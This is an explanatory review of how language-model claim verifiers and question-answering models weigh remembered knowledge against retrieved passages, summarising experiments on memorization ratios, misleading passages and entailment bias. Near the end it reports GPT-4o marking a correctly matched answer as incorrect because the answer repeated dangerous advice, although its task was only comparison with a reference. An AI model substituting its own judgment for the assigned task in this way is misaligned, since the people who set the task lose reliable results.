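# When language models judge claims by what they remember instead of the retrieved evidence

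## What a claim verifier does and how memory enters its verdict

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether written sources support a factual claim. In many current systems, a large language model makes the final decision. The system searches for passages about the claim, puts them into the model's prompt and instructs the model to return a label such as "supported" or "refuted". Researchers call a model in this role a verifier, or a judge, and its label the verdict.

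A verifier also has information before it receives any passage, because training on large amounts of text lets a language model state many facts without a document. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A knowledge conflict occurs when this knowledge, or memory, disagrees with the text in the prompt, and the verdict can follow either one. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of such disagreements, gives the example of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A passage reports that Matt Garman became its chief executive in June 2024, while the model's memory still has Andy Jassy in the job. Such conflicts often arise without anyone having made a mistake, because the world changed after the training data ended.

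### From claim to verdict

A claim such as "Matt Garman is the chief executive of Amazon Web Services" may stand alone, or a program may have extracted it from a longer text. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked samples of them. Their pipeline extracts up to ten claims per article, each stating a single fact and naming its subject.

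The next step is to search for evidence. Saeed and Razniewski search with only the subject's name, so that the article's wording cannot bias the search towards pages that agree with it. Other systems search with the claim itself. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) rank passages by the words they share with the claim and by how close they are to it in meaning, then merge the two rankings and keep at most eight passages. The verifier then takes the claim and passages together as input and returns a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

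If no page about Garman's appointment reaches the prompt, retrieval has failed, and the verifier cannot fix that by reading more carefully. If the verdict is wrong even though the page is in the prompt, the error is in the verifier's judgment, and another search won't help. An accuracy score does not distinguish these failures. Telling them apart requires knowing which passages should have been retrieved, so evaluations use gold evidence, which annotators have marked as correct and sufficient for the verdict.

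Pavlíček and colleagues traced the gold evidence for 293 claims through to the verdict. The claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two benchmarks built on Wikipedia, and from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. The verifier, a small model (Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters), first searched tiny stores that held only annotated evidence. It made 62 errors on claims that had gold evidence, and in 56 of them the complete evidence was in the prompt. When the researchers swapped in the full collections, including some 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, errors rose to 90, and the complete evidence was in the prompt for only 20. In 37 cases the store lacked the evidence, and in 28 the search missed it. The 20 is an upper limit, because for AVeriTeC in the full collections the researchers could check only that the cited pages had been retrieved,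 not that the relevant sentence had. With the same verifier, the share of errors that look like judgment failures fell from nine in ten to about two in ten, so that share depends on the store as much as on the model.

In one of their cases of judgment failure, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence stating that the holiday does honour those contributions. The verifier concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting it, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The surrounding program then found no supporting passage, so a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". Memory may have played no part in this failure.

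Another way to isolate judgment is to keep the retrieved evidence fixed and change the model. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar did this with 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, giving three models the same five retrieved sentences for each claim (*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, 2026). On a separate tuning set, the five sentences included at least one gold sentence for 94% of claims. In the main test, Mistral 7B labelled 57 of the 152 contradicted claims as supported and Qwen3 8B labelled 2 that way, a difference that retrieval cannot explain because both models saw the same sentences.

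### Support and truth

Whether a verdict is wrong depends on which of two easily confused tasks the verifier was given. In the support task, it judges whether the given passages support the claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. In the truth task, it judges whether the claim is true, using the passages and any other information it has. An editor checking whether a footnote backs up a sentence needs the support task, while a reader deciding whether to believe the sentence needs the truth task.

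The truth task and the support task differ most clearly when a true claim is paired with a passage that does not mention it. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) uses the claim that the Eiffel Tower is located in Paris to illustrate a verifier that has no passages and must derive a score, such as 0.98, from the model's internal signals. If a verifier instead received a passage giving the tower's height and opening year but no city, "supported" would be the correct verdict for the truth task, but the support task would require "not enough information". A benchmark that scores only truth would give the verifier credit for answering "supported" from memory.

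In real cases, people disagree about how much a reader may infer from the evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that two named men got eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The gold passage mentions the pair, the bacon and the sentence but not the names. The annotators accepted it as support, and so did a 9-billion-parameter verifier, treating the missing names as a minor gap. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family returned "not enough information" because nothing in the passages tied these names to the event. It returned the same verdict on 59 of the 105 claims that annotators had labelled supported. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger model's reading is arguably more faithful, but the benchmark scores it as an error. A mismatch with the gold label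 is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that memory has interfered.

The support task also can't exclude everything a model learned in training. The verifier has to know that "CEO" and "chief executive" mean the same thing. In the error-tracing study, annotators accepted a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. One verifier did not, and many films are both. The workable rule is that the verifier may use what it learned in training to interpret words but not to settle the facts in dispute, though some cases are borderline.

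### Four routes to the same wrong verdict

In the Garman example, suppose the passage correctly names him as chief executive, so "Supported" is the right verdict in both tasks. Suppose also that the verifier's training data ended before June 2024, so its memory has Jassy as chief executive.

The verifier may ignore the passage about Garman and return "refuted" because it would have given that verdict without the passage. It may also misread the passage, for instance by taking "starting June 2024" to mean a future appointment, and return "refuted" after concluding that Garman does not hold the job yet. Or it may overrule the passage, correctly reading that the text names Garman but returning "refuted" because it remembers Jassy and treats the text as mistaken. Ignoring and overruling are both forms of memory override, in which the verdict follows memory when the task required it to follow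 the evidence.

A verifier can also be misled, which happens when a retrieved page displaces a correct belief. For example, a newer model may correctly remember Garman but be given an outdated or forged page that names Jassy. If it believes the page, the verdict is again "refuted". That is an error in the truth task but the right answer in the support task, because the page does contradict the claim. Overruling the page is never appropriate in the support task, but in the truth task a verifier is right to reject a forged page. Liu and Roth found that in some published experiments models relied too heavily on memory, while in others they followed the documents.

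All four routes end in the same one-word verdict, so the verdict alone often fails to identify the cause. A correct verdict can also hide the problem, because a verifier that ignores every passage will still score well on claims it remembers correctly. Written explanations help a little, but in the Labor Day case the reasoning contradicts the verdict within a single reply.

A related experiment on generated answers suggests that it is hard to tell from the output whether a model answered from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered the passages so that any answer still containing the original value must have come from memory. It then tested whether an automatic support checker, which scores how strongly a passage implies a statement, could identify those answers. On one model, checking each answer against the passage it cited gave a score of 0.532, where 0.5 is chance. The answers from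 memory received higher average support than those drawn from the passages, 0.329 against 0.214, although none of the 35 cited passages contained the value in question. The sample is small, but three other checkers did no better when they scored each answer against its best-matching passage.

To find the cause of a verdict, researchers have to intervene. They can ask the same model to judge the claim without evidence, which gives its prior verdict, or they can change or remove the passage and see whether the verdict changes. A single change still proves little, because a model can give different verdicts to identical requests. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated a full run of their error-tracing study with identical requests for all 293 claims, 20 verdicts changed.

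### When a belief deserves weight

In the truth task, holding on to a belief against a contradicting passage can be perfectly reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{passage})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{passage})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{passage}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{passage}\mid\text{false})}$$

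Suppose a verifier gives a claim a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, before reading a passage that contradicts it. If such a passage is ten times as likely to turn up when the claim is false as when it is true, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 0.66. The verifier should be less sure but still judge the claim more likely true than false. A likelihood ratio of 19 would make the odds even. With a ratio of 100, the odds fall to 0.19 to 1, a probability of about 0.16, and the verifier should judge the claim more likely false than true.

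The ratio depends mostly on the source. An anonymous forum post might have a ratio of 10, and a company's own announcement a much higher one. For Garman the ratio should be high, since executives change jobs and companies seldom get their own chief executives' names wrong. Two independent passages with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100, but two copies of one article still have a combined ratio of roughly 10.

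The calculation also assumes that the model's 0.95 confidence is accurate. If the model is right only 70% of the time when it reports that much confidence, the starting odds are 7 to 3, and even the weaker passage lowers the probability to about 0.19, so the model would no longer be justified in sticking with what it remembers.

In the support task, this arithmetic does not apply because the verifier's prior belief should not affect the verdict. A passage that names Garman as chief executive supports the claim whether the verifier initially gave the claim a probability of 0.95 or 0.05.

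### Writing the task into the prompt

System builders mostly try to specify the task through instructions. For the truth task, *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a decision based on the provided information "and your internal knowledge". A support prompt excludes that knowledge, as in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), which tells GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, "Do not use outside knowledge." *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) uses two prompts, one that holds the model strictly to the evidence and another that supplies no document and asks the model to use general knowledge.

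A verifier needs a separate rule for claims that the evidence does not mention. Saeed and Razniewski use the labels supported, refuted and insufficient, and they instruct the verifier to label such claims "insufficient", "NEVER" refuted. Evidence refutes a claim only if it contains a positive statement that contradicts it. In their prompt's worked examples, the claim that a school was founded in 1920 is refuted if the evidence gives 1850, but the label is insufficient if the evidence covers only the school's location and art programmes.

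Treating missing evidence as contradiction can greatly change a verifier's results. In a random sample of articles by gpt-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Saeed and Razniewski found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. A verifier that counted insufficient evidence as refutation could have reported that the model was wrong nearly a third of the time. The GPT-6 Astra prompt has only two labels and marks both missing and contradicted claims "not supported". This is enough to decide whether a sentence may stand, but it doesn't separate the two cases.

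The verifier, gpt-4.1-nano, did not always follow its instructions. Saeed and Razniewski added a program that searches the explanation behind each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes the verdict to "insufficient" when it finds one. The program changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. A human annotator reviewed 99 verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 for each label, and agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" verdicts but only 81.8% of the "refuted" ones.

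The phrase search covers only refuted verdicts. A verifier also breaks the prompt's definition of "supported" when it remembers that a claim is true and marks it supported even though the passage doesn't address it, and its explanation may contain no telltale phrase. In their comparison of model sizes, Pavlíček and colleagues tried to prevent this with the instruction "Do not fill gaps with memorized world knowledge", but their verifiers still returned decisive verdicts on some claims after the researchers removed the gold evidence.

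## Question-answering experiments that set memory against a passage

Much of the evidence on conflicts between memory and text comes from question answering. Researchers first record a model's answer to a question without any passage. They then supply a passage that gives a different answer, ask the question again, and count how often the model repeats its earlier answer and how often it gives the one in the passage. Because the two answers differ, researchers can usually tell whether a reply came from memory or the passage, which they often cannot do with a verdict such as "refuted".

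*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War. A passage states that the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and the model answers "Germany". A program then replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and changes nothing else. A model that follows the passage would now answer "Taiwan", but the model in the paper's example answers "Germany" again.

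They summarise many such replies in a memorization ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies that give the original answer and $p_s$ the share that give the substitute. Suppose a model sees 100 altered passages and gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. The ratio is 20/70, or about 29%, because it excludes the 30 other replies. A low ratio can also mislead because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) explains, a model that never knew the original answer will have one too. This problem partly affects the results of Longpre and colleagues, because they selected questions that the model answered correctly when shown the original passage, not when shown no passage.

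### Swapped names and fluent passages

The models in the 2021 experiments were versions of T5, a text-generating model, that the researchers trained to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. A model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of search-engine queries, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, compared with up to 75% for one trained on NewsQA, which uses news articles. On Natural Questions items held back from training, the ratio was 27.1% when the answer had appeared elsewhere in the training data and 1.5% when it had not. For answers that had appeared in training, the ratio also rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

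Some of this reliance on memory came from the training procedure. The memorization ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues trained models on less relevant passages and fell when they used gold passages. A model that often trains on passages without the answer can learn to answer from memory.

Two years later, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argued that swapping names also makes the passage easy to disbelieve. In one example, the altered text calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C.

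They therefore had ChatGPT write contradicting passages from scratch. One says that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and an entry on the government's website. They kept an item only if a separate model judged that each passage supported its answer, and only if the model under test repeated its original answer when shown its own supporting text. Each of eight models then chose between its remembered answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". The models tended to keep their remembered answers when the passages had only had names swapped, but mostly switched to the passage's answer when the passages were fluent.

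The result changed again when a passage supporting the remembered answer appeared alongside one that contradicted it. The table shows the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

| Model | 2 contradicting | 1 supporting, 2 contradicting | 1 of each | 2 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% |
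| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That seems too harsh for the truth task, at least in the balanced columns. If two equally good passages point in opposite directions, their likelihood ratios cancel, and Bayes' rule leaves the verifier with its prior belief. Other results are harder to justify this way. PaLM 2, a Google model, had a ratio of 38.6% when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came second. ChatGPT also needed more detail to accept a passage that contradicted its memory. When the researchers cut the contradicting passage down to its bare answer, ChatGPT's choice of that answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. Cutting the supporting passage the same way made almost no difference.

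When a model's memory was wrong in these tests, the contradicting PopQA passage usually gave the true answer. The low ratios therefore reflect both cases where the passage corrected the model and cases where it misled the model.

### The size of the error and the strength of the belief

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated cases where the passage corrected a model's wrong answer from cases where it misled a model that was right, and varied how wrong the passage was. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, then altered the answer in each source passage to different degrees.

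One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage. It changed its answer to 30 when the passage gave the correct dose, but also to 45 when the passage gave that wrong dose. When the passage gave 3, 12 or 300, it still answered 20.

When GPT-4o's memory was right and the passage was wrong, it gave the passage's answer 60.8% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When the passage was right and the memory was wrong, each model gave the passage's answer about 90% of the time and its remembered answer about 4% of the time. Both models could distinguish good passages from bad ones to some degree. But the altered passages included doses ten times too high and cities called "Miameme", which a model can reject without knowing the answer.

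Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer when it had no passage. At the steepest slope they found, each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability went with a fall of 4.5 points in how often the model followed the passage. Bayes' rule requires a change in this direction, but even the steepest slope is shallow enough that a model still accepts many passages that contradict its most confident answers.

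When the researchers added four more documents, chosen for their similarity to the question, GPT-4o's adoption of the wrong answer fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. But the extra documents also made Claude Opus less likely to use a correct passage. It did so 90.1% of the time when the passage stood alone and 77.8% of the time when it was one of five.

### Real documents against wrong memories

In ordinary use, a retrieved document is often right and the model is out of date or mistaken. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested that situation in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked open models questions from six existing datasets, kept those the models got wrong from memory, and then supplied the genuine passage. For example, when asked what disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, a model answered malaria from memory, but the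 answer in the passage was cholera.

Across the datasets, Llama 2 7B and two Mistral models kept their original wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On average, Llama 2 7B switched to the correct answer 77.0% of the time and to a different wrong answer 21.3% of the time. Its errors were far more often new wrong answers, which may reflect misreading, than repeats of the old one.

In the few cases where models kept a wrong answer from memory despite the passage, that answer was more likely to appear in the passage. For example, when asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, one model answered Beyoncé from memory. It gave the same answer when shown a passage saying that Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 32% to 88% of these cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28%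 of all cases.

Kortukov and colleagues then inserted the remembered answer themselves, after the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of stubborn replies by Llama 2 7B from 1.4% to 12.5%. Part of the increase might come from a tendency to repeat any name placed next to the question. Inserting a wrong answer that the model had never given would show how much.

### Why the numbers seem to disagree

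*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) presents the disagreement as a contrast between models answering from memory 47% of the time in the 2021 study and following the passage 96% of the time in the 2023 study. The 47% is doubtful because Longpre and colleagues' text and tables report no such rate for answering from memory, only maximums of 20% and 75%. One table does include 47.5%, but as the share of 40 stray answers that the model had made up. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result with two fluent passages on PopQA, where the other seven models tested ranged from 84% to 98%.

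Even with better figures, comparing the two papers could not isolate the effect of fluency, because one tested models that the researchers had trained for a single task and the other tested general chat models. The 2023 paper alone provides stronger evidence, since it gave both kinds of passage to the same models. But its fluent passages also repeat the false answer and add supporting details, so they differ from the swapped passages in more than coherence.

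In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested how elaborating a false statement, or following it with unrelated text, affects the answers of 31 models. Their basic prompt makes one false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for the capital of Poland. Replacing the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 0.19. They also kept the single false sentence and put unrelated prose about plant cells between it and the question. The effect varied by model. In Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, the share of false answers rose from 29% to 93%, but in newer model families it often fell, by as much as 38.8 points.

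The plausibility of the substituted answer explains another part of the disagreement. Longpre and colleagues also tried nonsensical swaps. When they replaced a number or date with a name, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. This is consistent with GPT-4o's rejection of a 300 mg dose. Experimenters who pick substitutes at random will include more absurd ones than those who ask a chat model for a convincing passage, so they will see models answer from memory more often.

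The results also depend on which questions each study used. The 2021 study kept questions that the model had answered correctly, whereas the real-document study kept only questions that it had answered wrongly. Models probably give up many of their wrong answers easily. ClashEval shows the same contrast within one model. GPT-4o stuck to its answer 32.7% of the time when the answer was right and 4.1% of the time when it was wrong, although the wrong passages were also less plausible than the right ones.

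The remembered answer has more influence when it also appears in the prompt. Xie and colleagues added a passage supporting it, and in the Super Bowl case the genuine article happened to mention it. Search results may often contain it too. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Liu, Ning and colleagues ran unambiguous questions through Google and found that about 25% returned conflicting answers among the top ten results. But removing the original answer from every passage does not eliminate the influence of memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested systems that read many passages at once and still found a memorization ratio of 2% to 15% after the researchers had altered every passage.

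### The same conflict in five tasks

All these experiments used question answering, where the model is normally supposed to rely on the passage. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested whether a conflict does more damage when the task requires knowledge. The researchers began with questions that have at least two documented answers and identified which one each model believed. An answer counted as a belief only if the model gave it consistently across several rewordings of the question and rejected the alternative.

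Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's belief and two that contradicted it, one plausible and one implausible. For example, one question concerns the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believes that a boulder from an asteroid impact made them, the plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one is a dance party.

The passages then went into five tasks:

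- copying the sentence that answers the question
- answering from the passage alone
- answering from memory alone, with the passage as a distraction
- reporting both the passage's answer and the remembered one
- answering from two passages that disagree, with no instruction about which to trust

The researchers tested Mistral 7B, two sizes each of OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. In the copying task, conflict between the passage and the model's belief made little difference, and some models did slightly better on implausible passages. In the passage-only task, every model scored lower when the passage contradicted its belief. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with its belief.

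GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error in the memory-only task, using the passage when it should have relied on memory. It gave its own earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not the order of the three conditions.

When two passages disagreed, a model had to acknowledge both answers. All six models scored higher when the contradicting passage was implausible than when it was plausible, by 1.8 to 13.2 points. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 with an implausible passage and 59.7 with a plausible one.

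Sun and colleagues also added an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the belief. This helped the models in the passage-only task but hurt them in the memory-only task. Repeating the passage until it was equally long also helped in the passage-only task, and it distracted the models less in the memory-only task.

The results support the idea that conflict matters more when a task needs knowledge, but the tasks also differed in format. The copying task asked for a sentence from the passage, while the others were multiple-choice questions that required an explanation first. Poor reading is a less likely explanation, because the pattern held on items where the model had copied the right sentence, at least when it was highly confident.

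### Commitment, instructions and wording

Jeripity Venkata sorts the earlier findings into three regimes. When a passage stands alone, its quality decides whether the model follows it. When the passage competes with a remembered answer, the model's choice depends on how well it knows the fact. When the instructions name the source to use, they largely determine which one the model follows.

He tested the account on five models with 450 PopQA questions, using single-sentence false statements rather than the long persuasive documents of some other 2026 tests. With the statement alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In a second version, the model first gave its own answer, and the next message said that a new source disagreed. Claude then followed the statement 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. In this version, Claude followed the statement more often when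 the subject was less famous, on 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed.

The instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. The own-knowledge prompt also included a warning that the document might contain errors, so the difference reflects both the instruction about which source to use and a reason to distrust the document.

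The materials probably account for much of the gap between these near-perfect scores for following a document and GPT-5.2's 31-point loss in *Task Matters*. A sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" answers the question almost word for word, so the test resembles the copying task, where conflict did little harm.

Jeripity Venkata did not test his claim about passage quality, which rests on the 2021 and 2023 papers. He did not deliberately vary fluency or plausibility. The test by Fouilhé and colleagues comes closer, but it complicates his account because models often kept the remembered answer even though the false statement again stood alone. Post-training, which follows the initial training on large text collections, raised the share of remembered capitals by 41.4 points in the Instruct version of Ministral 3 but lowered it by 10.0 points in Qwen3.

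Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, as in 2021. Much of the small models' apparent openness to false statements came from not knowing the answers, since some could not name a single book's author even without a false statement in the prompt. Seventeen of the 31 models gave the remembered answer more often for better-known countries, but the largest, Qwen3 32B, did not. The wording of the question could matter more than model size or how well known the country was. Switching from a question-and-answer format to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed how often Qwen3 14B gave the remembered capital by up to 95 percentage points. The researchers also cite earlier work in which individual attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words, switched between favouring memory and favouring the prompt after a slight change in the conflict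 between the two.

### From choosing an answer to judging a claim

A verifier is given a claim to check, whereas a question-answering model has to produce an answer. Suppose the claim is that the United States fought Germany in the First World War, and the evidence is the altered passage about Taiwan. In the question-answering test, answering "Germany" is a clear sign that the model relied on memory. In the support task, "not enough information" is a defensible verdict, because declaring war on Taiwan doesn't rule out fighting Germany as well. The conflict arose in question answering because the question called for a single answer. A claim about a country's capital would still conflict with a passage that swapped in another city, since a country normally has only one capital.

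The claim also puts a candidate answer into the prompt. If the model remembers that same answer, the verifier is in a similar position to the model that read about Beyoncé, and it may rely on memory more than it would for an open question. Xie and colleagues' data offer weak evidence of this. With two contradicting passages, seven of the eight models kept their remembered answer more often on StrategyQA, whose questions take a true-or-false answer, than on PopQA. For Vicuna 7B, a small open model, the ratio was 44.9% on StrategyQA and 1.7% on PopQA. StrategyQA questions also require several steps of reasoning, so the answer format may not be the cause.

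Most of these experiments don't include irrelevant passages, the equivalent of evidence that doesn't address a claim. Xie and colleagues tested such passages on PopQA. Given only an irrelevant passage, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time and its remembered answer 9.8% of the time. Llama 2 7B almost never chose "uncertain" and took an answer from the irrelevant text 92.4% of the time. A verifier that behaved like Llama 2 7B would find support or contradiction in passages that contain neither, and memory would play little part in the error.

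A model can also repeat an answer from a passage without judging it true. If it answers "Taiwan", it may only be reporting what the passage says. ClashEval's 60.8% therefore measures how often GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the passage's wrong one when prompted to use the supplied text. It doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would have marked the false statements true.

In a small test of judging itself, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 free-text answers and asked whether each matched a reference answer. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human annotators and 0.90 between the humans. One question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being judged was also that most tooth pain can be handled at home, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil.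 GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the answer with the reference.

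## Entailment judgments that follow what the model remembers

One long-standing test of language understanding resembles a verifier's job more closely than question answering does. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true too. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", because a company can own something it never bought. The fact that both statements are true does not affect either judgment.

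Checking a claim against a passage has the same form as judging entailment, with the passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The three usual labels, entailment, contradiction and neutral, correspond to "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". An "entailment" answer is therefore a memory override if the model gives it because it remembers the hypothesis.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, named this failure attestation bias. A hypothesis is attested if the training text probably stated it in some form, and a biased model judges attested hypotheses to be entailed regardless of the premise. The models they tested, Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B, are long out of date, and so are their scores, but the tests are still useful.

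Nobody outside the companies could search the training data, so the researchers showed each model the hypothesis without a premise and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as attested. In a fact-checker, this answer would be the prior verdict, the one the model gives before it sees any evidence.

### Random premises

The main experiments used Levy/Holt, a collection of pairs of short statements. Both statements in a pair name the same two things and differ only in the predicate, the phrase that links them. McKenna and colleagues took the pairs in which one statement entails the other but not the reverse, such as "India exports tons of rice", which entails "India exports rice". The test set had 1,784 pairs, half of them entailments.

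A model might say "entails" more often for attested hypotheses because the premises in those pairs do entail them. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the predicate in each premise with a random one that suited the same kinds of names. In one pair, the premise that George Bush was the Governor of Texas became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Living in Texas doesn't make someone a politician, so the right answer changes to "no", but the hypothesis is still just as true and well known.

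LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to wrongly answer "entails" when it had already judged the hypothesis true. GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely, and PaLM 2.0 times. GPT-3.5 gave this wrong answer for 41.3% of the hypotheses it had judged true. It also did so for 18.8% of the others, so memory was evidently not the only reason it accepted random premises.

The prompt put each pair into a sentence such as "If George Bush resided in Texas, then George Bush is a politician from Texas". This could be read as a question about whether the second half is true, rather than whether the first half supports it, but the prompt also included the three entailment labels and four worked examples, one of which explained that owning does not imply buying.

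### When the right answer runs against memory

McKenna and colleagues also split the original pairs by whether judging from memory would give the right answer. It would when an attested hypothesis follows from its premise, or when an unattested one does not. It would give the wrong answer for a pair such as "Google owns YouTube" followed by "Google bought YouTube", because the hypothesis is well known but doesn't follow from the premise.

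They scored the models on confidence as well as on the label, using the probability $p$ that a model gave to its chosen answer:

$$S=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5p & \text{if the answer is "entailment"}\\0.5-0.5p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An "entailment" answer with a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.9, and a "neutral" answer with that probability becomes 0.1. The researchers then varied the cutoff above which a pair counts as entailed and recorded precision (the share of accepted pairs that are real entailments) and recall (the share of real entailments that the model accepts) at each cutoff. The score is the area under the resulting curve, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect performance gives 100.

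When memory disagreed with the label, GPT-3.5's score fell from 85.0 to 10.8, LLaMA's from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM's from 79.1 to 31.5.

Although these scores are close to chance, GPT-3.5 must have used some information from the predicates as well as its memory. If it had answered "entails" exactly when it judged the hypothesis to be true, it would have been right on 947 of the 1,784 pairs, or 53%. Its actual precision and recall imply that it got about 68% right.

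The drop was also smaller on RTE-1, an older benchmark whose longer, more varied sentences are more like a fact-checker's input. GPT-3.5 fell from 84.6 to 47.5 and LLaMA from 62.1 to 37.4, but PaLM fell only from 87.1 to 83.4. The one-way pairs in Levy/Holt are difficult by design, and a model that cannot determine from the words whether one statement follows from another may rely more on memorized information.

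GPT-4 had a more limited test on Levy/Holt. The test used a different measure, F1, which combines precision and recall, and a majority vote of the three older models' outputs determined which hypotheses counted as attested. GPT-4 beat the best score possible by random guessing by 14.8 points when memory agreed with the label and by 5.6 points when it didn't.

### Changing the names

If a model recognises a hypothesis by the names in it, new names should cut it off from the memory. Whether exporting tons of something entails exporting it has nothing to do with India or rice. McKenna and colleagues therefore replaced the names in both statements, either with types such as "location X" and "food Y" or with real names of the same type, drawn at random from the rarest or the commonest in a large news collection. The right answers stayed the same. Recall on Levy/Holt did not:

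| Names in the pair | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Types | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Random rare names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Random common names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

The researchers concluded that names work as an index to memory, and that the more text about something a model was trained on, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about it. All three models did better on sentences with rare names, such as "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies", though these are no more natural than the other altered sentences, including one in which Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith. This suggests that the oddness of the altered sentences alone doesn't explain the result.

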